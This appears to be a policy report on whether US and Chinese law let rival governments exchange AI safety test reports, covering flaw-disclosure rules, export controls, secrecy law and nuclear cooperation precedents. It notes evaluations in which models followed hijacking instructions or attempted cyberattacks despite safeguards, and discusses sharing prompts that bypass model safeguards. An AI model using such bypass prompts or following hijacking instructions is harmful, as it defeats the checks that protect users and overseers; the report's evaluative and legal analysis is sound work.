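In practice, China strongly encourages companies to report software flaws to its industry ministry. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The rules allowed that, but the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. A Chinese AI developer aware of this case will probably report a flaw to the ministry on the same day it tells the software's maker.

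The two-day deadline can also affect American tests. The rules apply to makers in China, which probably includes a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary if it supplies the product there. If the San Francisco developer reports the flaw to the Canadian company, and that company has such a subsidiary, the Chinese government may learn of the flaw two days later, probably before a fix exists. Lostri and colleagues say the rules effectively help China stockpile flaws for offensive use. Early reports would make that possible, but they would also help a ministry protect Chinese hospitals.

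### The ban on telling foreigners

Article 9 of the rules forbids giving information about an undisclosed flaw to any organization or individual outside China except the product's maker. The Shanghai developer therefore cannot report the flaw to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, even if American hospitals run the program and attackers have already found the flaw. The article has no exception for foreign governments or emergencies, and no procedure for getting permission.

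A careful company would assume that the ban covers private messages as well as public releases. A lawyer could argue that it does not cover a confidential message to one government, because the article's opening words address people who release flaws to the public through websites, the media, conferences or competitions. But the ban concerns flaws that are still secret, so on that reading it would do very little. The rules also do not define what counts as information about a flaw, so it is uncertain whether the company could even say, without naming the program, that a serious problem exists in hospital software.

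The ban ends when the flaw becomes public. Normally, a person who finds a flaw must wait for the software maker to fix it before publishing. If earlier publication seems necessary, the finder and the maker must assess it together and report to the industry and police ministries, which make their own assessment before publication. Even after a fix, the rules forbid publishing programs made specifically to exploit the flaw.

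The data rules may also apply. If a ministry designated the flaw as important data, the developer would need a security assessment before telling even the Canadian maker, and the wait would defeat the purpose of the report.

China does not appear to have amended the 2021 rules. The online tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* as in force, and Chambers still describes the two-day deadline in 2026. Because the three agencies issued the rules, they could add an exception for an official exchange without asking the legislature.

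### China's new proposal on methods of finding flaws

A test report also contains information about how the model found the flaw, and China proposed new controls on such methods in October 2026. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to the catalog of restricted exports, including 23 in AI. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the government would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find flaws and ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, Xinhua reported. The spokesperson said such technology could harm China and "common human security" if non-state actors obtained it.

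The draft should not stop the Shanghai developer from reporting the location of one flaw to the software's maker, because that location is not a technology for finding flaws. It is more likely to affect the part of a test report that explains how the developer equipped its model to search for flaws. The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. It also does not treat giving foreigners online access to a restricted model as a technology export, so American testers could still run their own cyber tests on a Chinese model over the internet.

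The public could comment until November 15. Meanwhile, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let its owner come under foreign control. The commerce ministry can require registration in other cases. Describing a method in a test report does not obviously fall under any of the three named cases, but a company would be wise to ask.

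### American controls on intrusion software

The San Francisco developer has to check the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new control-list entries for hacking and surveillance tools and created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), as DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) explains. BIS imposed the controls for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2022).

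The entries depend on the term "intrusion software", which roughly means software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections in order to take or change data, or to make a program run an outsider's instructions. The control list covers the systems and software used to create, deliver or control intrusion software (entries 4A005 and 4D004) and the technology for developing it (4E001), but not the intrusion software itself. A detailed explanation of how to write an attack program therefore falls under these entries, even though the working program may not.

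A sentence naming the hospital program and the severity of the flaw is not technology for developing intrusion software, but a transcript in which the model works out how to turn the flaw into an attack probably is. Exporting the transcript would then require a license for every country except Canada, unless an exception or exclusion applied.

License Exception ACE removes the license requirement for most countries, but it is narrow for China. eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the official text as of August 2026, sets these limits:

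- Government users in listed country groups, which include China, cannot receive cybersecurity items under the exception. The term covers government research institutes and telecom companies in which the state holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares.
- Private users in China can receive items only in certain cases. The exception allows many transfers to banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, and any transfer for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
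- Nobody can use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission.

A Chinese state-owned bank does not count as a government user because the definition excludes financial service providers. The exception also covers most deemed exports, so a Chinese security engineer in the San Francisco office can usually read the transcript without a license. A Chinese virologist there would need a license to read the transcript on Nipah virus.

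### The exclusion for reporting a flaw

A note to entry 4E001 of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempts vulnerability disclosure and incident response from that entry's technology controls, so the developer does not need License Exception ACE for them. The EAR define vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or discussing a flaw with people or organizations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. The definition does not require the recipient to be a private body or to be from a friendly state.

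Under this exclusion, the San Francisco developer could probably explain the hospital flaw to China's national computer emergency response team without a license, because that team coordinates fixes. But the developer would need a license to send the team a controlled software tool for delivering the attack, even if the purpose was to help it reproduce the problem. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes how BIS amended License Exception ACE in May 2022 and narrowed its carve-outs. The current text applies the limits on government users even to disclosure and incident response. The exception does let some national response teams receive such tools, but only in countries that also belong to a more favored group, such as Israel.

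| What the developer sends to fix the flaw | Private software maker in China | China's emergency response team |
|---|---|---|
| The program's name and the severity of the flaw | No license | No license |
| An explanation of the flaw and how someone could exploit it | No license | Probably no license |
| A controlled tool for delivering an attack | No license, under ACE | License |

The exclusion depends on the purpose of the message. A developer that describes a flaw in a test report is using it as evidence of the model's capability, not trying to get it fixed. The developer would probably need a license to attach the full transcript to a report for a Chinese ministry as evidence that its model gives serious uplift, but probably not to send the same pages to the response team so that it could protect hospitals. The developer should therefore put the flaw in a separate notice and leave it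 out of the report.

The Entity List and the rule on military-intelligence users could still block the notice, especially if the developer knew that the response team would forward details of the flaw to China's security services. Secrecy law could also block it if the flaw was found in one of the US government's classified cyber tests.

### What each country lets a tester tell

An American developer has no general duty to tell its government about a flaw in another company's product. For flaws that its own testers find, the United States government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell the product's maker or keep the flaw for intelligence or law enforcement. Its 2017 charter favors disclosure but allows secrecy, and it exempts flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly.

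| Who would learn of the flaw | Private tester in China | Private tester in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The product's maker | Encouraged, even if the maker is foreign | Allowed without a license, even if the maker is in China |
| The tester's own government | Encouraged; compulsory within two days if the tester made the product | Voluntary |
| The rival government, before the flaw is public | Forbidden | An explanation is probably allowed if it goes to a body that coordinates fixes |
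| The rival government, after the flaw is public | Allowed for the published information | Allowed for the published information |

The Chinese ban makes a fair exchange difficult. Under the planned incident channel, an American company could lawfully warn of flaws, but a Chinese company could send nothing in return until a fix was out. American officials might then discourage such warnings even though the EAR allow them.

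### Two cases from 2026

The largest test of reporting flaws to a software's maker came in October 2026 and involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Researchers had noticed the flaws in 2024, but they stayed unfixed because nobody had found a way to exploit them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). Calif, a California security company, used AI to show that attackers could exploit them and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the software. InternetUA's summary of an essay by the journalist Chang Che dates the discovery to August, so the developers had about two months to prepare a fix. Telling the foundation counted as vulnerability disclosure under the EAR, so it needed no license, wherever PHP's developers lived. A Chinese company could also lawfully have told the foundation.

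The foundation released the fix worldwide on October 21, so users in both countries could install it without either government having to share a secret. But details had leaked before the fix was ready. The Xinhua report *PHP安全漏洞曝光后 黑客攻击激增* (袁, 2026) says the head of the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions soon after it. *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that banks, railways and tax offices from Tokyo to Helsinki shut down services. Most of the attempts seem to have failed, though a week later one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks.

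A public fix also helps only those who install it. After a week, operators in the United States had fixed more than a quarter of their potentially vulnerable services, while operators in China had fixed only 4 percent, according to the InternetUA summary. Che concludes that China's centralized system collects flaws well but is bad at getting them fixed. One week's figures for one program are weak evidence for that, but they suggest that China would have benefited from time to prepare.

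Warning Beijing early would also have been risky. The security company Dream says a Chinese attacker used the PHP flaws and another one to break into servers linked to the US government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). This is one company's account and does not show that the Chinese government was involved. Still, officials in Washington would probably cite it as a reason not to send China details of the next flaw before a fix is ready.

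The second case was much less dangerous and involved Chinese models. In September 2026 China published 119 proposals for new data security standards and invited researchers everywhere to look for weaknesses. A team from Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China compiled 556 findings in two months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Chinese AI models helped find 63 of the weaknesses, 25 of them critical. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory used its own model to find weaknesses in three proposals and notified the designers.

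Finnish and Chinese researchers could work together so openly because the proposals were experimental. Hardly anyone was relying on them, so a published weakness gave attackers little to use, and a draft standard probably does not count as a network product under the 2021 rules. If the same team had found a flaw in encryption that Chinese banks already used, the rules would have barred the Chinese members from telling their Finnish colleagues until the flaw was public, unless the Finns worked for the maker.

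## Legal ways to permit an exchange

The two governments could permit much of an exchange under the laws they already have. Some routes need only a decision by whoever ran the test, and the most demanding need a treaty or an act of Congress. These are the American routes, from least to most demanding:

| Route | Who must act | Time | What it can free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer or agency that ran the test | No legal wait | The finding, scores and outline of the method |
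| Testing the rival's open models | The government that wants the results | About a week in the fastest cases | Everything the tester produces itself |
| Declassified summary | The agency that classified the information | No set deadline | A finding or score based on secret information |
| Export license | The Commerce or State Department | A month or more | Controlled answers and transcripts |
| Transfer by a US agency | The agency, within its legal powers | Days, if urgent | Some passages that a company could not send |
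| Presidential waiver | The president, often with a report to Congress | Nine weeks in a 1998 case | Military technical data |
| New statute or treaty | Congress, or the president and the Senate | Months to years | Answers about nuclear weapons |

### Publication

When a developer publishes a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, the Chinese government can read it like anyone else. No agency has to approve the card unless it contains classified or controlled information. Once a description of a test method is on a public website, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) no longer control it, so the developer's staff can go through that text with Chinese testers without a license. They would have to stop if the questions led to controlled details that the card left out.

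Governments publish test reports too, sometimes on a rival's model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and a week later the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. It never gained full control, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

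The report gives the finding, the scores and enough of the method for a Chinese laboratory to repeat the browser test, which Carnegie Mellon University had already made public. It contains no transcripts or working attacks. Even a report on a rival's model can reveal something about the tester's own side, and this one showed Beijing how well American models attack networks with their safeguards switched off.

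Publication is legally easy but depends on politics. According to Asia Society, administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2026 to pause its evaluation reports while agencies carried out the new executive order on cyber tests. The Kimi K3 report came out the next month, so the pause was either short or incomplete. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the government.

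### Testing the other side's open models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a rival government can produce its own test report without needing anything from the developer's country. CAISI has done this with several Chinese models. Its first published evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, found that the most secure of them was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was weaker than leading American models at cyber and software tasks. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model's overall abilities were about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

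These headline results mostly cover general ability, cyber skills and security, but biological risk matters at least as much for a warning. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a separate evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

Chinese readers also have a reason to discount CAISI's reports. When the first DeepSeek evaluation appeared, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A report that is also used to promote American AI may be accurate, but a rival will want to repeat the test before acting on it.

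China can do the same with American models whose weights are public, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it gains less because American companies keep their strongest models on their own servers. This route also works only after a release, although the Kimi K3 testers published four days before Moonshot planned to put the weights online. They used a hosted service, which limited the tests they could run.

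A government that tests a rival's open model must still follow its own laws when it shares the results. CAISI's transcripts would be American technology under the EAR even if a Chinese model generated them, and US officials could classify the results.

### Declassified summaries

If a finding rests on secret information, the agency that classified the information can declassify the finding or write a summary that omits the secret information. Executive Order 13526 sets no deadline for an agency that acts on its own initiative, so an official could do this in a day. In exceptional cases, the order also lets officials declassify information whose disclosure would still do some damage, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs that damage.

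An agency doesn't have to publish what it declassifies, so it could declassify a single sentence and give it to China privately. But the agency must be willing to let anyone have that sentence, since a journalist could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Declassifying it is still probably easier than sharing it while it is classified, because China would struggle to meet the security conditions for receiving classified information.

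Different officials must approve nuclear summaries. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Energy Department can declassify Restricted Data that it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". (The statute still refers to the department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission.) If the data mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments must agree, and the president decides if they do not. Congress does not vote on these decisions. The departments might well clear a statement that a model gives serious help with weapon design, but they could not clear a working design, because publishing it would create undue risk.

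The two departments can also move weapons data out of the Restricted Data category and protect it as an ordinary defense secret. Even then, the Atomic Energy Act forbids sending the data to another country without a formal agreement.

### Licenses

A license is the usual way to send controlled answers and transcripts. In its application, the developer names the recipients and describes the technology. Under the EAR, agencies must decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though requests for more information pause that period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions, such as a list of people who may read the material. Its licenses normally last four years, long enough to cover several generations of models.

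A multiyear license is difficult in practice because nobody knows what the next model will output. The developer could ask for permission by subject, such as production technology for ten named viruses, and withhold output on anything else. BIS would then be approving passages it had never read, and for China it would probably insist on reading each one.

The State Department's policy is to deny licenses for China, so licensing offers little help with passages controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Unclassified nuclear technology is less restricted. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that sending nuclear information abroad requires a nuclear cooperation agreement between the two countries only if the information is Restricted Data. Otherwise, authorization from the Secretary of Energy is enough.

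Companies that share technical findings without a license risk serious penalties, even when they mean to help with safety. In 1996 engineers from the American satellite maker Loral helped review a failed Chinese rocket launch, and the company sent findings to China without State Department approval. A congressional committee later investigated Loral and another satellite maker, Hughes. Loral paid $14 million to settle with the government, and Hughes paid $32 million.

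### Transfers by US agencies and the Wolf Amendment

Government exceptions in the EAR and ITAR sometimes let a US agency send material that a company cannot. The agency would need to show that the transfer serves a legally authorized program or an official use, which its lawyers could settle in days for an urgent warning. It also needs funds it may lawfully spend on the work, and Congress has restricted those funds for one White House office.

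The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science. Asia Society names OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, as a possible participant in the AI dialogue with China. In April 2011 Congress barred OSTP and the space agency NASA from using that year's funds "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law specifically authorized it. The restriction is named after Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded both agencies.

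OSTP tested the restriction almost at once by taking part in two meetings with Chinese officials in May 2011. That September, the Justice Department's *Unconstitutional Restrictions on Activities of the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) argued that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to conduct diplomacy and choose who conducts it. It said that Congress may refuse to fund an activity but may not use conditions on spending to control that power. The opinion concluded that most, and perhaps all, of OSTP's planned activities were diplomacy and could go ahead, along with the preparation for them.

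Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), disagreed three weeks later. GAO (2011) found that OSTP had violated both the restriction and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money Congress has not made available. OSTP had spent $3,500, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*. Agencies normally follow the Justice Department's legal opinions, so GAO's finding did not oblige OSTP to stop, but the dispute showed officials that attending a meeting could hurt them politically.

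Later spending laws repeat the amendment and let OSTP proceed with an activity if it first certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of giving China information with national security or economic security implications, and involves no Chinese officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights abuses. OSTP could perhaps certify a discussion of public test methods, but it is very unlikely that it could certify the transfer of an unpublished weapons test.

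The amendment is a small obstacle to an exchange because it concerns only bilateral work and does not cover the Commerce, Treasury or State Departments, so CAISI could send a report without OSTP. The Justice Department's argument protects only the president's choice of negotiators, and the department acknowledges that Congress has its own powers over foreign commerce. A president who used the argument to justify handing over nuclear secrets in violation of the Atomic Energy Act would be making a much bolder claim.

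### Presidential waivers

The president can order the disclosure of most classified information that is not Restricted Data. The president can also lift the 1990 suspension of military exports to China by submitting a report to Congress, and either step could happen quickly.

Bill Clinton used a different waiver under the same 1990 act. The act had also suspended civilian nuclear cooperation with China under a 1985 agreement that the two countries had never put into practice. On January 12, 1998, Clinton certified that China met the conditions on nuclear nonproliferation and waived the sanction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. Congress's review period ended on March 18.

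Clinton's decision shows that a president can reopen a sensitive field with China without a new law if Congress has written a waiver into the old one. However, this took almost 13 years from the signing of the agreement, and most of that time passed before anyone signed a waiver. Clinton also opened only civilian cooperation and gave China no right to Restricted Data.

### China's counterparts

China's routes run through ministries rather than its legislature:

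| Route | Who must act | Time | What it can free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassification | The organization that classified the matter, or its superior | No set deadline | A finding, score or longer summary |
| Approval to give a secret to foreigners | Public rules name no office for AI tests | None published | Any layer, in principle |
| Security assessment for important data | The Cyberspace Administration | At least 57 working days if every step takes its full time | Questions and transcripts |
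| Export license | The Ministry of Commerce | 45 working days, with no fixed limit for the most sensitive cases | Controlled production steps |

Declassification is the simplest option because the organization can choose which sentences to release. The laboratory can then give the Americans a text it would be content to see in public. Approval to provide a secret abroad would suit a transcript that China wanted only the US government to read. This approval requires a confidentiality agreement, so American officials would have to decide what they could promise. Neither declassification nor approval replaces data clearance or an export license, and a declassified transcript may need both.

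The level of approval a Chinese institute needs may depend on its American counterpart. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, the head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations himself in 1994, provided they complied with Chinese law. He needed approval from higher up if foreign officials took part. A Chinese physicist who arranged the contacts advised Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to come as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". China has since passed its data and export-control laws and rewritten its secrecy law, so a laboratory director probably has less freedom now. But if the same distinction survives, a Chinese institute could agree to compare test methods with an American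 university sooner than with CAISI.

### How Congress opened nuclear secrets

Only a new law or a formal agreement can allow the United States to share the answer key to a serious test of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge with a rival state without publishing it. Congress has loosened the Atomic Energy Act several times, each time giving officials more freedom to share nuclear secrets.

The original Act of 1946 ended the wartime exchange of weapon secrets, even with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb. In 1954 Congress let the president share information with allies for defense planning and training. In October 1957, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower promised Britain that he would ask Congress for authority to share more, and Congress passed the amendment the following July. The amendment permits exchanges of weapon design information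 with a country that has made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons and contributes substantially to mutual defense. China has made such progress but does not qualify because it does not contribute to mutual defense.

The next changes concerned former enemies. In 1992 Congress allowed the president to publish Restricted Data about the American nuclear stockpile if Russia and other former Soviet states agreed to release theirs. It repealed that clause in October 1994 and, in the same act, created a route that does not require an alliance. As set out in U.S. Code's *International cooperation*, the president can authorize the Energy Department to give "another nation" Restricted Data necessary for one of four purposes:

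- controlling and accounting for nuclear material
- controlling and accounting for nuclear weapons
- verifying a treaty
- setting international standards for classifying nuclear weapons data

The president must find that the exchange promotes the security of both countries and poses no unreasonable risk. The two governments must also conclude an agreement for cooperation, which goes to Congress. The other country must guarantee that it will protect the data, and the U.S. Code forbids it to pass the data to unauthorized people or beyond its control without American consent. Congress has 60 days in session to block the agreement by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

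China could therefore receive some nuclear test material under existing law if the two countries first concluded a treaty that needed verifying. The text does not require the treaty to limit nuclear weapons, so lawyers could argue that a treaty limiting the help AI models give with such weapons would qualify. They would still have to show that the inspectors needed the secret answers and could not work with scores alone. The fourth purpose might support a more modest agreement, without a treaty, on which nuclear questions a test may safely contain, though that reading is untested.

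The amendments show that Congress can loosen even the strictest American secrecy law, and can do so within a year when the president presses for it. Congress might not do so for China, however. The 1958 exchange was with a close ally, and no agreement with Russia or China under the 1994 provision appears to be in force. Ordinary nuclear treaties and agreements do not authorize such exchanges. For example, the White House told Congress that the US civilian nuclear agreement with Russia permitted no transfers of Restricted Data.

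### The 1994 agreement on warhead safety

On December 16, 1994, the United States and Russia signed an agreement that let them discuss nuclear warhead safety without exchanging classified information. *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994) limits the exchange to technical information on three subjects, chiefly how to keep warheads safe and secure during dismantlement and storage.

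The agreement let either side mark information that was neither secret nor public as "sensitive". The recipient then had to limit the number of readers, use the information only for the agreement's purposes, and get consent before showing it to outsiders. A steering committee from both countries' energy and defense ministries approved the program by consensus. Neither side could sue the other over damage caused by using the information. The rules on handling sensitive information would still apply if the agreement ended, unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

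Almost all of this could be copied for AI test reports, but keeping the reports confidential would cause a problem. A confidential report does not count as published, so marking a transcript "sensitive" would protect it from outsiders but leave it under American export controls. The 1994 agreement did not solve this problem, because it required each side to follow its own laws.

*A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of people who ran the exchange. Russian specialists asked for talks on dismantlement in December 1992. The next summer, American laboratories began holding small unclassified workshops, with approval from the State and Energy Departments, while the governments considered a formal agreement. The scientists knew one another by the time negotiations opened in February 1994, and three short rounds produced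 a text by early summer. The agreement took effect in June 1995.

At a workshop in 2000, specialists from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory explained how to use a common solvent to remove explosives stuck to warhead parts, and the Russians said that the Americans had given them "a gift". The agreement let scientists talk, but export controls still limited what equipment they could send. Russian officials believed they had been promised fast computers, which the State and Commerce Departments never allowed them to have.

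The two governments renewed the agreement in 2000 and let it lapse in 2005. Participants disagree about why it lapsed. Several Americans blame their own side for adding arms-control projects that pushed the work toward more sensitive subjects. A Russian participant describes a long dispute over American proposals on liability and intellectual property. Together, these accounts suggest that an AI agreement would last longer if it kept to a narrow list of subjects and settled liability at the start.

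This is the closest precedent for an agreement on test reports, and it shows that former enemies can share sensitive weapons information without rewriting their secrecy laws. It is weaker evidence for the present case, because Russia in 1994 was short of money and eager for American help, and China in 2026 is neither.

### The laboratory exchange with China

The United States has also tried a similar exchange with China, and the legal permission was simple because no new statute or treaty was needed. In May 1994 Hecker's laboratory sent the Energy Department a proposal for working with China's nuclear weapons scientists. In July Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the department to begin (Prindle, 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*).

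A committee from six US agencies, including OSTP, oversaw the laboratories' contacts with China. The State Department limited the early work to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, although Hecker had also wanted to discuss basic science and the safety of China's weapons. Workshops began only in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to guard and account for nuclear material.

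Then a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The committee finished its classified report in January 1999, and newspapers soon published the accusations. American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and China ended contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. The committee's report suggested that the scientists had met without proper control. Di Capua (1999) replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. A government panel found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, but recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts because they might have value for safety and nonproliferation.

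Hecker is not a neutral witness, since he had promoted the exchange and led one of the accused laboratories. By his account, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration wrote to China in late 2003 offering to resume the exchange. The Chinese general in charge asked for a new letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration would agree only that it had been legal, and China's weapons laboratory stayed out.

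The exchange shows that American law allowed government weapons scientists to meet their Chinese counterparts on approved, unclassified subjects. Because their program excluded test results and weapon designs, it is not evidence that they could have shared either. The exchange also shows that a lawful exchange has little protection once people suspect that it helped a spy.

The United States shared technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union but refused to share it with China. Hecker says that Chinese specialists showed interest during a visit by Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, who supported the idea but could not persuade Washington. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a lack of earlier contact between experts helped prevent the transfer. Neither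 account identifies a law as the reason.

Civilian cooperation recovered sooner than the weapons exchange. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories worked with Chinese agencies to improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. China's weapons scientists took little part because the US government had still not sent the letter their general wanted.

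## One test report taken through both legal systems

Suppose a developer in San Francisco and a state institute in Beijing have each tested whether a new model would help someone make biological weapons, and their governments want to swap the reports. Both models answered questions about producing Nipah virus and about modifying anthrax to resist treatment. Each government has added a secret annex comparing a few answers with what its intelligence agencies know. During the tests, each model also found an undisclosed flaw in a DNA-analysis program that laboratories in both countries use. Neither side has published anything. The recipients are civilian agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on the American side and a health agency on the Chinese side.

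The table sorts each layer of the two reports into one of four groups. "Lawful" means the sender alone can decide whether to make the transfer. "Approval" means officials can allow the transfer under existing rules. "Barred" means somebody would first have to waive or change a rule. "Uncertain" means it is unclear from the published rules whether the transfer is allowed.

| Layer | American report to Beijing | Chinese report to CAISI |
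|---|---|---|
| One-line finding | Lawful: not "technology" under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Uncertain: Article 64 of the State Secrets Law, on work secrets |
| Scores and thresholds | Lawful: not "technology" | Uncertain: Article 64 |
| Description of the method | Lawful: no control-list entry for general test methods | Uncertain: Article 64 |
| Questions and answer key | Nipah answers: approval, EAR entry 1E001. Anthrax answers: barred, ITAR section 126.1 and the 1990 suspension of military exports | Approval: export license, entry 1E301 |
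| Transcripts | The same split | Approval: export license, and a security assessment if a ministry has designated the data as important |
| Ways found past safeguards | Usually lawful: no control-list entry | Uncertain: Article 64 |
| Comparisons with secret threat information | Approval: the agency that classified the information, under Executive Order 13526 and the disclosure rules | Approval: State Secrets Law, though no public rule names the office |
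| Software flaw | Approval if the report explains how to exploit it: EAR entry 4E001 | Barred until the flaw is public: Article 9 of the 2021 rules |

### The hard cells

The top rows of the American column depend on the secret annex. If the developer wrote its finding before anyone on its staff read the annex, the finding is its own work and the developer can send it. If the developer changed "some help" to "serious help" because of the annex, the finding restates classified information and moves from "lawful" to "approval". The wording could be the same in both cases, so the developer should keep a dated copy of its first conclusion.

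A single American transcript can fall into two groups. The Commerce Department could license the Nipah passages, but the anthrax passages would need an exception from the State Department and a report from the president to Congress. Someone has to separate the two sets of passages before the developer applies for either approval. The test questions are easier to share than the answers because a question that states no production steps usually needs no license, though sharing a question would still spoil it for future tests.

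The row on safeguards covers a prompt that gets a model to answer despite its safeguards. Such a prompt concerns how to operate the model, so the developer could probably send it to Beijing without a license, unless it knew that the recipient would use it for weapons work. Few developers would want to send it, even where the law allows it.

Most of the uncertainty in the Chinese column comes from work secrets. According to CBL Translations, a legal translation service, agencies can change what counts as a work secret through later rules, and work secrets get less rigorous protection than state secrets because disclosing them does less harm. The institute could avoid the problem by publishing its finding after a secrecy review, which may be easier than sharing it with CAISI alone.

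Under China's data rules, the transcripts need a security assessment only if regulators have identified them as important data, according to the law firm Pillsbury. No public notice appears to cover AI weapons tests, so the institute can probably skip the assessment unless a ministry sends it a letter identifying the transcripts as important data.

Only the American side has a partial solution for the software flaw. The developer can probably explain the flaw to China's emergency response team in a separate notice without a license.

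### The layers a checker needs

Suppose the Chinese report says that the institute's model gives no serious help with biological weapons. CAISI would want to know how hard the testers tried to get such help from it. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that a low score helps to rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the testers drew out the model's full performance. Setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and testers do not always report the setting.

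To judge that, CAISI would need the prompts, the questions and at least some transcripts, which are among the hardest layers to send. A warning needs less supporting evidence, since a government has little reason to invent a danger in its own country's model. The laws therefore interfere more with a reassuring report, which a rival has more reason to doubt, than with a warning.

Experts who started from safety instead of law have reached a similar order. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out the early thinking of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. It suggests publishing high-level methods and findings, along with harmless sample questions. Detailed methods and fully specified threat scenarios would go only to trusted networks. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model would go only to those who need them, such as the developer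 or a security agency. The brief reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim.

The match suggests that the laws restrict these layers for a reason. Much of the information that would let a reader check a biological test would also help someone make the weapon, or get the model to help. The exception is ways to bypass safeguards, which the forum puts in its most private group but American export law mostly does not restrict.

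A secure testing environment may eventually let CAISI run its own questions on the Chinese model without showing them to the institute. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments suggesting that such an environment can keep the test data private. Export law would still apply to any controlled answer that came back.

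### What researchers would share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four kinds of cooperation and ask whether each would advance AI generally, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They judge that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification research (technical ways to confirm claims about an AI system) and on shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. They consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder.

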